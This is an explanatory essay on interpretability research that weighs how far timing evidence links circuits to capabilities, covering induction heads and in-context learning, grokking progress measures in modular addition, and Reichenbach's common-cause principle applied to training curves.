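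Removing most of the other heads made the token-loss difference larger, as if the models had become better at using context. The team attributed this to tokens that a model can predict either from general knowledge of language or from context. When an ablation harms the general knowledge, context improves the predictions more, and the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grows. So a change in this score after an ablation does not always mean a matching change in the model's ability to use context.

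Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP blocks. In an attention-only model, the output is almost a sum of the heads' contributions, so removing one head comes close to measuring its share. An MLP block might rely on two heads but work well enough with either, so removing them one at a time would make both look unimportant. Removing a useless head might also shift the MLP block's input and break it. Even in attention-only models, heads that do similar jobs can partly compensate for each other.

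The team listed two results as unexplained because they did not match the general pattern. In the six-layer model with MLP blocks, removing one induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed in the second half of training, yet removing it also had an effect similar to undoing the transition.

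"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" graded its ablation evidence separately for the claims that induction heads account for some and for most of in-context learning. For small attention-only models, it graded the evidence as strong and causal on both claims. For small models with MLP blocks, the evidence was strong for "some" and medium for "most". The paper left the grade blank for large models because it included no ablations of the full-scale models. Each ablation takes more compute in a bigger model, and there are more heads to ablate, so the total compute grows with roughly the 1.33rd power of the number of parameters. By that rule, ablating the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 10,000 times as much compute as ablating the 13-million-parameter one.

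### From small models to large ones

The remaining three arguments are meant to close this gap. The first uses examples from the 40-layer model. The team picked three heads that passed the usual tests for induction heads on random text and looked at what else they did. One copied repeated passages word for word. Another, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next, even though the word order differed.

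The study tested the third head on a made-up classification task. Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number from 0 to 3 that labelled the type of pair. When the model had to predict the number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, and often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged to a different type.

These cases make it believable that induction heads in a large model do more than copy. But the team chose only three heads, and the model's answer may not depend on what a head attends to. The translation head, for example, did not always directly raise the probability of the right word, and the team guessed that later layers processed its output further. They graded this argument as "plausibility", and only for large models. It concerns the mechanism claim, not what happened during training.

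Like the examples, the next argument supports the mechanism claim, but it is closer to a deduction. If a head finds earlier cases and copies what followed, it must help wherever text repeats itself, so induction heads must contribute *some* in-context learning. In a two-layer attention-only model, the only rival explanation the team could see was basic copying heads, which one-layer models also have without showing the large gain. The team graded the argument as strong evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning in both groups of small models, and as medium evidence in large ones. For the claim that they contribute most of it, the grade was weak in small attention-only models and left blank elsewhere. The team had not yet reverse-engineered induction heads in any model with MLP blocks, so outside the attention-only models the argument rests on how the heads behave rather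 than on a reading of the weights.

The last argument is continuity between small and large models. Both show the same transition, with similar amounts of in-context learning before and after it and similar paths through the window. If large models used a different mechanism, one might expect some sign of it in these measurements. The team graded this argument as "analogy". It only extends to large models whatever the small ones have shown, without adding new evidence about any of the three claims.

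The team based each overall grade on the strongest argument for that case. The grades were strong and causal for small attention-only models. For large models they were medium, labeled "correlational and mechanistic" for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and "correlational" for the claim that they contribute most of it. The second claim is the study's most ambitious. Its smeared-key grade is weak, its ablation and reverse-engineering grades are blank, and two other arguments get only "plausibility" and "analogy", so its medium grade comes from the coincidence in time, which the team could date least precisely in large models.

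### The team's own doubts

Olsson and colleagues raised most of these problems themselves, including the 15 or so checkpoints for large models and the possible common cause in learning to combine layers. In their discussion of continuity, they developed the common cause into what they called the most compelling alternative. Larger models have more heads, so they have room for circuits that small models do not. If all circuits that combine heads across layers form in the same window, then above some size the other circuits could together account for more of the gain than induction heads do. The one-layer smeared-key model is not evidence against this version, which concerns the additional circuits in large models.

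They also warned that the mechanism might change after the window even though the score stays constant. They could not explain why growing ability and growing difficulty should balance so exactly, and considered whether the improvements available from context might not get harder at all. Function-vector heads are a candidate for a later mechanism, since Yin and Steinhardt found them mostly distinct from induction heads.

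Olsson's team also cited outside results that seemed to conflict with their hypothesis. O'Connor and Andreas had found that keeping only the nouns in the context could improve a model's predictions, which is odd if the model relies on matching exact sequences. Olsson's team replied that this happened only when O'Connor and Andreas retrained the model on the altered text, and that the differences were small.

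### What the study did not claim

The abstract of the induction-head study claims "strong, causal evidence" only for small attention-only models, and "correlational evidence" for larger models with MLP blocks. Later accounts sometimes present the study as if it had established causation in general. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites it among studies that "demonstrated the causal relationships" between induction heads and in-context learning by manipulating the heads. That is fair for the small models, but the survey does not separate them from the large ones, although it adds that the theory still needs more ablation studies.

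The study's wording may have encouraged the stronger reading. The heading of its main part refers to arguments that induction heads "are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning", and a reader who stops there could easily mistake the hypothesis for a result. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which reports that induction heads and in-context learning change together when the training data is changed, correctly calls it a hypothesis.

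The team saw the transition in every model with more than one layer, but those were all transformers from one company, each trained only once. Yet *Momentum Attention* (2026) summarises the finding as "universal" across model scales and architectures. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens also does not apply to other models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) dates induction circuits to about 6 billion tokens on one dataset and 20–23 billion on another.

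Other researchers later ran the missing ablations in large models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and measured the effect on few-shot tasks instead of the token-loss difference.

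## What do the grokking studies show about the order of events?

In the induction-head study, the circuit and the capability appeared in the same window of training, and the checkpoints gave little information about which came first. The order is much clearer in small networks that grok, because thousands of training steps pass between the first growth of the circuit and the rise in test performance. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of such a case.

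Nanda's group took the idea of a progress measure from Barak, Edelman and colleagues. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) studied how networks learn parities (whether an odd or even number of certain bits are 1). Barak's group proved that training would amplify a certain mechanism, and used a rougher argument to choose a quantity that tracks it. Nanda's group instead worked out the algorithm in a finished network and then looked for traces of it at earlier checkpoints. They described a hidden progress measure as a metric that precedes the sudden change, varies more smoothly than it, and is causally linked to it. Timing can establish the first two properties but not the causal link.

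### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each training step used the whole training set, so a step is the same as an epoch (one full pass through the data). The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

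The finished network places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by rotation. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Turning through the angle for *a* and then the angle for *b* ends at the angle for *a* + *b*, and going past a full turn takes care of subtracting 113. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input number into a list of values, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
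2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these using cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. The output weights use the results to compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every candidate answer *c*.
4. The network adds these cosines over several frequencies to get the logit of *c*, its raw score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities.

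A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For every frequency the network uses, this happens only when *c* is the right answer. One frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but some wrong answers give a cosine very close to 1.

Take *a* = 60 and *b* = 70. The sum is 130, so the right answer is 17. The table gives the cosines for three candidates at three of the network's frequencies, counting each frequency equally:

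| Candidate *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 1.30 |

At frequency 14, the wrong answer 9 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. Frequency 35 distinguishes 9 from the right answer, but the wrong answer 1 still scores close to the right one. Frequency 52 distinguishes 1 as well. Only the right answer scores the maximum at every frequency.

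There is strong evidence that the finished network works this way. Its embedding has noticeable weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and its later parts rely on five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the predicted cosines at these five key frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each.

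All of this supports the mechanism claim. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) accepts that such experiments show which components a trained network uses to generalize, but points out that they do not fully explain why training produces a Fourier circuit. Gradient descent did not have to find the circuit just because it can solve the task.

### Restricted and excluded loss

To follow the circuit through training, Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two progress measures. They computed the restricted loss at each checkpoint as follows:

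1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record the 113 logits for each.
2. Use a Fourier transform to rewrite the logits as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*.
3. Keep the constant term and the waves for cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) at the key frequencies, and set everything else to zero.
4. Compute the loss from the logits that remain.

To compute the excluded loss, they removed only the waves at the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs alone. They expected memorized answers to be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few would barely raise the loss. The loss would rise much more if the network relied on the Fourier circuit.

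Both measures are therefore ablations, repeated at every checkpoint. A low restricted loss means the circuit's output would give good answers by itself. A high excluded loss means the network can no longer fit its training data without the circuit. Since both procedures edit the final logits, neither shows which heads or neurons produce the waves.

### Circuit first, test loss later

The two measures divide the main training run into three phases:

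| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the network memorizes its training pairs without using the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, training loss and test loss both stay flat, while the excluded loss, which is the training loss computed with the key frequencies removed, rises. This rise means that the network is gradually shifting from its memorized answers to the circuit that uses those frequencies, even on pairs it already gets right. On new pairs, the memorizing components still produce wrong answers that outweigh the circuit's output. In the cleanup phase, the network loses those components and the test loss drops.

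A researcher who looked only for simultaneous changes would misread this run. Test loss starts to fall thousands of epochs after excluded loss starts to rise, so the researcher might conclude that the circuit had little to do with the improvement. Two other changes do coincide with the drop. During cleanup, the sum of the squared weights falls sharply, and the weights become much more concentrated on a few frequencies. A researcher who dated the circuit by that concentration would report that it began to form during cleanup, at the same time as the drop in test loss, although it had been growing since long before.

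The order also complicates the formation claim, because the circuit's output was already growing while the test loss stayed flat, so its growth alone was not enough to lower that loss. Cleanup alone would not have been enough either, since removing the memorized answers from a network with no circuit would leave it guessing. The sudden drop apparently needed both. The two phases are also not sharply separated, because the restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit may still have been improving then.

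The three phases appeared in the same order in the four additional runs. All five networks finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times, even though only the random seed had changed. This variation in timing makes it less likely that a fixed event in the training schedule caused the order.

The long delay depends on scarce data. The network generalized immediately when the training set contained 60% or more of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues found the same contrast in a two-layer attention-only transformer trained to predict repeated stretches of random tokens. When they trained it on fresh sequences at every step, training and test loss fell together in one sharp drop, which they attributed to induction heads forming. The model grokked when they trained it on only 512 sequences. This may help explain why induction heads and in-context learning appeared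 together in the language models. A model that rarely trains on the same text twice has few memorized answers that could hide a new circuit's effect.

### What the measures can miss

Researchers cannot compute the restricted loss in this form during training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. The frequencies also differ between runs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces this variation to the random initial weights, which determine the frequencies a two-layer network adopts. Nanda and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest. This doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance, but it still assumes that the network will end up with a Fourier circuit.

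A measure defined this way detects early versions of the final solution well but is poor at detecting anything else. If the network made early progress by a method it later dropped, the restricted loss could stay high throughout. The excluded loss might fail to distinguish that method from memorization, because it groups together everything outside the key frequencies.

Even among Fourier solutions, a fixed rule for what counts as the circuit can give the wrong answer. Some networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, generalized even though their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, for addition modulo 31, networks trained with ordinary backpropagation needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, while networks trained with DFC, a different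 learning rule, needed 9.3.

The circuit can also appear to form much earlier under a different test. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons to add modulo 97. Their input weights formed square waves, which switch between a high and a low value, instead of the smooth waves in the transformer. For each neuron, Swaroop measured the strongest frequency and the positions of its waves, then replaced all its weights with ideal waves of the same frequency and positions. The network with replaced weights had substantial accuracy on unseen pairs, even at the checkpoint where the original network had only just fitted its training data and had a test accuracy near zero.

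The most extreme case came from networks trained with 30% of their labels deliberately wrong. These never generalized. Their final accuracy was 0.40%, but it averaged 95.8% after Swaroop replaced their weights with ideal waves. The networks therefore already contained much of the information needed for the algorithm.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network has already encoded. But the replacement made every neuron's wave clean and equally strong, which the network's own weights had not yet done. A circuit, in the sense used here, has to carry out a computation, and those weights did not yet do so reliably. The restricted loss is a stricter test because it uses waves that the network actually produces in its output, although it also removes the noise around them. The two methods can therefore give very different onsets for the "same" circuit even when both measurements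 are correct.

*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that existing measures describe properties the weights have when the weight-decay term is small, without proof that those properties are necessary for the term to reach a local minimum. It proposes a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and reports that this distance changes almost exactly as the test loss does. The measure may therefore be convenient for monitoring, but it provides little evidence about what happened before the test loss changed.

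### What causes the delay?

The falling weights during cleanup suggest another explanation for grokking, in which weight decay drives both the growth of the circuit and the fall in test loss. Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing the amount of weight decay. Without any, the network did not grok and the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Grokking came sooner with more weight decay than in the main run and later with less. The average delays ranged from about 3,000 to 20,000 epochs, though the appendix seems to list these two figures under the wrong settings.

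Other kinds of regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing, had mixed effects. With dropout at rates of 0.2 and 0.5, all three seeds grokked, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never produced grokking. The researchers speculated that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the Fourier algorithm needs it spread out.

These are interventions, so they are better evidence than the matching curves. They show that weight decay matters in this setup, but because weight decay acts on every weight at once, they can't separate its effect on the circuit from its effect on the memorized answers.

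Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed how weight decay might favour a generalizing solution over a memorizing one. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Suppose a memorizing circuit needs weights with a total norm (overall size) of 10, and a generalizing circuit needs only 6 to produce the same logits. If the weight-decay penalty is half the squared norm, it is 50 for the first circuit and 18 for the second. Once both circuits fit the training data, the network can lower its total loss by shifting weight to the second. If the generalizing circuit is also slower to learn, the result is grokking.

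Varma's team first checked this reasoning in a simulation that replaced the two circuits with lookup tables of adjustable strength. With all the ingredients present, the test loss fell late. When they made the generalizing table less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, training loss and test loss fell together.

The theory also made predictions about real networks. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while a circuit that computes the answer does not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if it is trained further on a dataset well below that size. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. Near the critical size, they also found networks that improved late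 but only partly, in one case to 83% test accuracy. As far as they knew, nobody had reported either behaviour before, so these results support the theory more strongly than a fit to the original curves would. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats this theory as an account of which solution the network ends up with, and adds a separate account of how long the transition takes.

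However, grokking doesn't always require the weight norm to fall. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. They used squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, so their setup differed from Nanda's.

Their explanation concerns how a network learns. In the lazy regime, its output is roughly

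*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀)

where *x* is the input, *w*₀ the initial weights and *w* the current ones. The gradient stays almost fixed, so the network is only finding a new combination of the features it started with. That may be enough to fit the training data but not to generalize. In the rich regime, the features themselves change. Grokking happens, on this view, when a network fits its training data lazily and learns better features much later. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a formal version, with a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow drift towards the rich one, and treats weight decay as something that can trigger or speed up the change.

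To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant, α. A large α keeps a network lazy for longer. On a polynomial task, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it could remove the delay. They report that adjusting α also made grokking gradually vanish in the one-layer transformer that Nanda's group had studied. The gap between training and test performance in modular addition therefore depends partly on how researchers scale the network.

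A third explanation involves rounding errors. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, examined why networks without regularization often fail to grok. After such a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, which doesn't change its answers. The softmax then adds numbers of very different sizes. At the usual 32-bit precision, a wrong answer whose logit is 17 below the right one is rounded away, because e⁻¹⁷ is about 0.00000004. Once this happens to every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero and the right answer stops contributing to the gradient.

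Prieto's team replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 then grokked without regularization, again while their weights grew substantially. The team also changed the optimizer so that it discarded the part of the gradient that only enlarges the logits, and this removed the delay before generalization. These results suggest that weight decay may be needed in ordinary runs partly because it keeps the logits from growing so large that learning stops.

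Weight decay still mattered in Nanda's main run, where its amount clearly affected the timing, but Gu and colleagues argue that it is not sufficient. In their analysis, minimizing the weight-decay term makes the embeddings more uniform, but the choice of training pairs limits how accurate the network can become. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization remains unclear. These experiments have produced the delay without weight decay and removed it in other ways, so the claim that weight decay causes grokking is too broad.

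### Disputes over the algorithm

A progress measure also depends on whether researchers have identified the right algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Fourier account from addition to other groups, which are sets of operations that can be carried out one after another. Its main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both.

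They concluded that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, and compares the product with the matrix for every candidate answer *c*. This assignment of matrices to rearrangements is called a representation. The comparison uses the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for doing *a*, then *b*, then undoing *c*. The trace is largest when the three steps together change nothing, which means *c* is correct. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the clock-like algorithm is a special case.

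The main network used two representations. It learned one around epoch 250, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other around epoch 50,000. Reporting a single onset for "the circuit" would hide this gap. Other networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues therefore argued that networks share a general algorithm but vary in their exact circuits, and that studying one network is not enough to understand the rest.

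In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues disputed the algorithm. They studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets. For example, the 120 rearrangements fall into five classes of 24 according to where the first object ends up. A network that tracks enough of these classifications can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

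The two accounts are hard to distinguish using the evidence a progress measure would use. Any signal that depends only on where the first object goes is a constant plus a part that lies entirely within one representation, the same one that Chughtai's network learned late. A researcher who tracked that representation through training would see it grow under either algorithm, and so could identify the onset correctly while misdescribing the circuit.

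Modular addition has a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could lead it to a different algorithm. The "clock" is the method that Nanda's group described. In the "pizza" method, the network averages the positions of *a* and *b* on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, and the network finds the answer from that line. Both methods use a few Fourier frequencies, so a falling restricted loss alone does not show which one is forming.

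### Do progress measures give advance warning?

Nanda's measures changed long before the test loss did, but only for a network whose final algorithm was already known. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the transition would come. Their result does not settle whether similar signals can predict onsets in language models.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested the idea on a simpler task. Their network had to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity. On a grid of all pairs, the correct answers form a checkerboard, so Lin and Wang computed the restricted loss by keeping only the constant term and the checkerboard pattern in the network's output.

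In the four runs they examined, this loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss, after a plateau of thousands of epochs. They evaluated the network every 25 epochs at that stage, so the lead spanned about two measurements. The excluded loss kept falling until close to the transition instead of rising through the plateau. Measures modelled on Barak's did no better. The weights' distance from their starting values grew early and then levelled off, and the signal for the rule in the last hidden layer rose only at about the time the test loss fell.

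The early warning seen in modular addition therefore does not appear in every task that groks. The parity network may still have been making hidden progress, since the restricted loss reflects only what reaches the output and the hidden-layer measure covered only one pattern in one layer. Lin and Wang did find evidence of an earlier change. At many points along the plateau, they raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalized.

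Early in the plateau, the size and direction of the change had no consistent effect. In their example run, starting around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, larger increases brought generalization forward and larger decreases delayed it. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% test accuracy. Across the 30 runs they analysed for this task, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, so a slow fall in the weight norm can't easily explain why this pattern appeared.

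The 30 runs came from 1,000 that the researchers screened for a long plateau and a sharp rise. Only 105 met these criteria, so the result may not hold for runs with a shorter plateau or a more gradual rise. The method is also of little use for forecasting, because the example run required 3,310 separate continuations of training, and the researchers could measure each response only after that continuation had generalized.

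## What else could make the two appear together?

Without the long delay seen in grokking, an argument from timing depends on how we explain two changes that happen in the same window of training. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic rule for such cases in 1956: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." In his example, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, two lamps in a room go out at the same moment. Both bulbs are unlikely to have burned out at once, so we look for a blown fuse.

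The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) puts the rule in terms of probabilities. Events *A* and *B* are correlated if p(*A* and *B*) > p(*A*) × p(*B*), so that they happen together more often than independent events would. Reichenbach's principle is that one of them then causes the other, or that some earlier event *C* causes both. A common cause must also screen off *A* from *B*, which means that

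p(*A* and *B* | *C*) = p(*A* | *C*) × p(*B* | *C*)

and that the same holds when *C* does not happen. Once one knows whether the fuse blew, the state of one lamp says nothing more about the other.

This leaves three possibilities for a circuit and a capability. The circuit may produce the capability, the capability may help build the circuit, or something else may produce both. The principle doesn't favour any of them.

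It also concerns kinds of event rather than single occasions. In another of Reichenbach's examples, two actors often fall ill on the same night because they eat together and sometimes share tainted food. With the encyclopedia's numbers, both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. Yet on a night when both are ill, there is a 12% chance that the food was fine. A single training run is like one of those nights, so even a well-established link between a circuit and a capability might not explain what happened in a particular model.

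### Shared trends and shared jumps

Reichenbach's rule applies to improbable coincidences, but many correlations over time are not improbable. Whelan (2011), in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, cites the statistician George Udny Yule's 1926 paper on why we sometimes get "nonsense correlations" between time series. The best-known philosophical example is from Elliott Sober's *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001). The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen steadily, so bread tends to be expensive in years when the sea level is high. Neither causes the other, and Sober thought a common cause implausible too, so he offered the pair as a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle.

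San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces Sober's illustrative data:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Both quantities are below average in the first four years and above average in the last four. They are therefore above average together half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if they were independent.

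Sober's critics disagree about how to answer his case. As San Pedro recounts, Kevin Hoover replied that these data show only an association within a sample, which doesn't establish a correlation in the underlying probabilities. Daniel Steel showed that pooling data from two periods can create a dependence even if the quantities are independent within each period. He concluded that the principle doesn't apply to data with trends, but still counted Sober's case as a genuine exception. San Pedro himself suggests that two rising series are bound to match, so the match is not an improbable coincidence and needs no causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, found problems with several of the defences and proposed a different version of the principle.

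Who is right hardly matters for reading training curves, because none of them takes the correlation as evidence that Venice and British bakers are connected. A network improves at many things as it trains, including grammar, vocabulary and copying, so almost any two of these will be strongly correlated across checkpoints.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare how each quantity changes from one time to the next, because later bread prices are independent of the sea level given earlier bread prices. In Sober's data, the correlation between sea level and bread price is 0.99. The correlation between their yearly changes is 0.47, which can't be distinguished from zero with only seven pairs of changes. The sea level rose by 3 in one year and by 1 in each of the others, while the bread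 price rose by 4 in three years and by 1 in the rest. The sea level's one large rise fell in one of the three years when the bread price rose by 4, which had a three in seven chance of happening by coincidence.

Shared jumps are stronger evidence of a connection than shared trends, because any two rising curves are correlated, while two unrelated jumps seldom fall in the same interval between checkpoints. The older encyclopedia entry opens with the example of two geysers, a mile apart, that erupt at irregular intervals but nearly always together, which hardly anyone would attribute to chance.

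This advantage shrinks if jumps are common or tend to come at fixed times. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked the loss on a million tokens of unseen text over five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent between runs. A match picked out from so many jumps is weak evidence, even if it recurs in the next run. A prediction made in advance about which tokens should improve, and when, would be much less likely to come true by luck.

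### How far a coincidence can take the argument

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how a match changes the probability of each explanation. Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that the circuit produces the capability, 0.3 that the two have a common cause, and 0.4 that they are unrelated. Under either of the first two explanations, the probability of a shared onset might be 0.95, allowing for measurement error. If the two are unrelated, it is 0.07, the chance that two random jumps fall in the same one of 14 intervals. All these numbers are illustrative.

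| Explanation | Before | Probability of a match | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit responsible | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.48 |
| Common cause | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.48 |
| Unrelated | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.028 | 0.05 |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.598. The match nearly rules out chance, but the two causal explanations remain equally probable because the match was equally likely under both. Finding the same match in a second, fully independent model would lower the probability of "unrelated" to 0.4% and leave the other two at almost 50% each.

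Someone who began with probabilities of 0.5 for the circuit and 0.1 for a common cause would end with 0.79 and 0.16. The circuit was already five times as likely as the common cause before any data came in, so the data don't favour it over a common cause, even though 0.79 looks like strong support. Olsson and colleagues' appeal to simplicity likewise bears on the starting probabilities. It may be a good reason to favour induction heads, but the coincidence doesn't strengthen it.

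If the evidence were a shared trend, even unrelated quantities would match with a probability of about 0.95, so all three probabilities would stay the same.

To tell whether the circuit or a common cause is responsible for the capability, a researcher needs an observation that the two explanations predict differently. Suppose an experiment blocks the circuit but leaves the suspected common cause alone, and the capability fails to appear. If that result has a probability of 0.9 when the circuit is responsible and 0.2 otherwise, the probability that the circuit is responsible rises from 0.48 to about 0.8. If the capability had appeared anyway, that probability would have fallen to about 0.1.

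The calculation assumes that only one explanation is true, but real explanations are rarely exclusive. A circuit could produce 40% of a gain while a common cause produces the rest through other mechanisms. Whether the circuit is responsible then has no yes-or-no answer, and the match in timing is equally compatible with the circuit producing 40% or 90% of the gain.

### A change in the training schedule

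A scheduled change in training, such as the end of the warm-up, may cause both the circuit's formation and the change in loss. If so, both should shift when researchers move the scheduled change. Measures unrelated to the circuit should also jump, and similar jumps should appear in networks that cannot form the circuit. The small one-layer models in the induction-head study showed no such jump, even though they had the same warm-up as the deeper models.

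The order of the training data could also explain the timing, though it is easy to overlook. If every model is trained on the same documents in the same order, a stretch of unusually repetitive text could cause all of them to start copying at the same token count. Shuffling the documents would test this, since copying should then start wherever the repetitive text now appears.

But even if the learning-rate schedule determines when both changes appear, the circuit could still cause the gain in capability. Suppose that ending the warm-up later delays both the induction heads and in-context learning. The higher learning rate may have allowed the heads to form, and the heads may then have produced the whole gain. The warm-up is a rival explanation only if it improves in-context learning without going through the heads. To find out, researchers would have to keep the schedule fixed and change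 the circuit.

### A common cause inside the network

An internal common cause is harder to exclude, because nobody has a list of candidates. Olsson and colleagues suggested the ability to combine layers as one candidate. Another possibility is a better representation of word order, which would make previous-token heads easier to build and also help with everything else that depends on word order.

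If a common cause is at work, the capability should still improve on schedule when researchers block only the circuit. Predictions should also improve in the same window on tokens that the circuit cannot help with, such as a word with no earlier match in the text. If induction heads are responsible, the gains should be concentrated on tokens that can be copied from earlier text. This second test needs only the saved checkpoints, but it is not decisive. Under a common cause the heads still form and copy, so some of the gains will be on repeated text either way.

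Many convenient experiments change both the circuit and the possible common cause. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a small task. Each prompt showed two labeled images and then a third image from the same class as one of them, which the model had to label. Increasing the number of image classes or possible labels delayed both the formation of induction heads and the drop in loss. This result makes chance less likely, but it doesn't count against a common cause, because harder data could have delayed that too.

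A researcher could look for a common cause statistically by searching for something that screens off the circuit from the capability, but this test is too easy to pass. San Pedro notes that in Sober's data, the event "later than the average year" passes it perfectly. In the last four years both quantities are always above average, so once we know a year is among them, the price of bread adds no information about the sea level. Yet he cannot see how being later could be a cause. He also cites a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues that one can extend any classical probability model to include a formal common cause for any finite set of correlations. In a training run, "after step 3,000" might likewise screen off the circuit from the capability without being a plausible cause of either.

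If a proposed common cause fails to screen off the correlation, that is also inconclusive. The 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if two events have two common causes, holding one fixed leaves the correlation due to the other. So if induction heads still track in-context learning after a researcher controls for layer combination, another common cause could be responsible.

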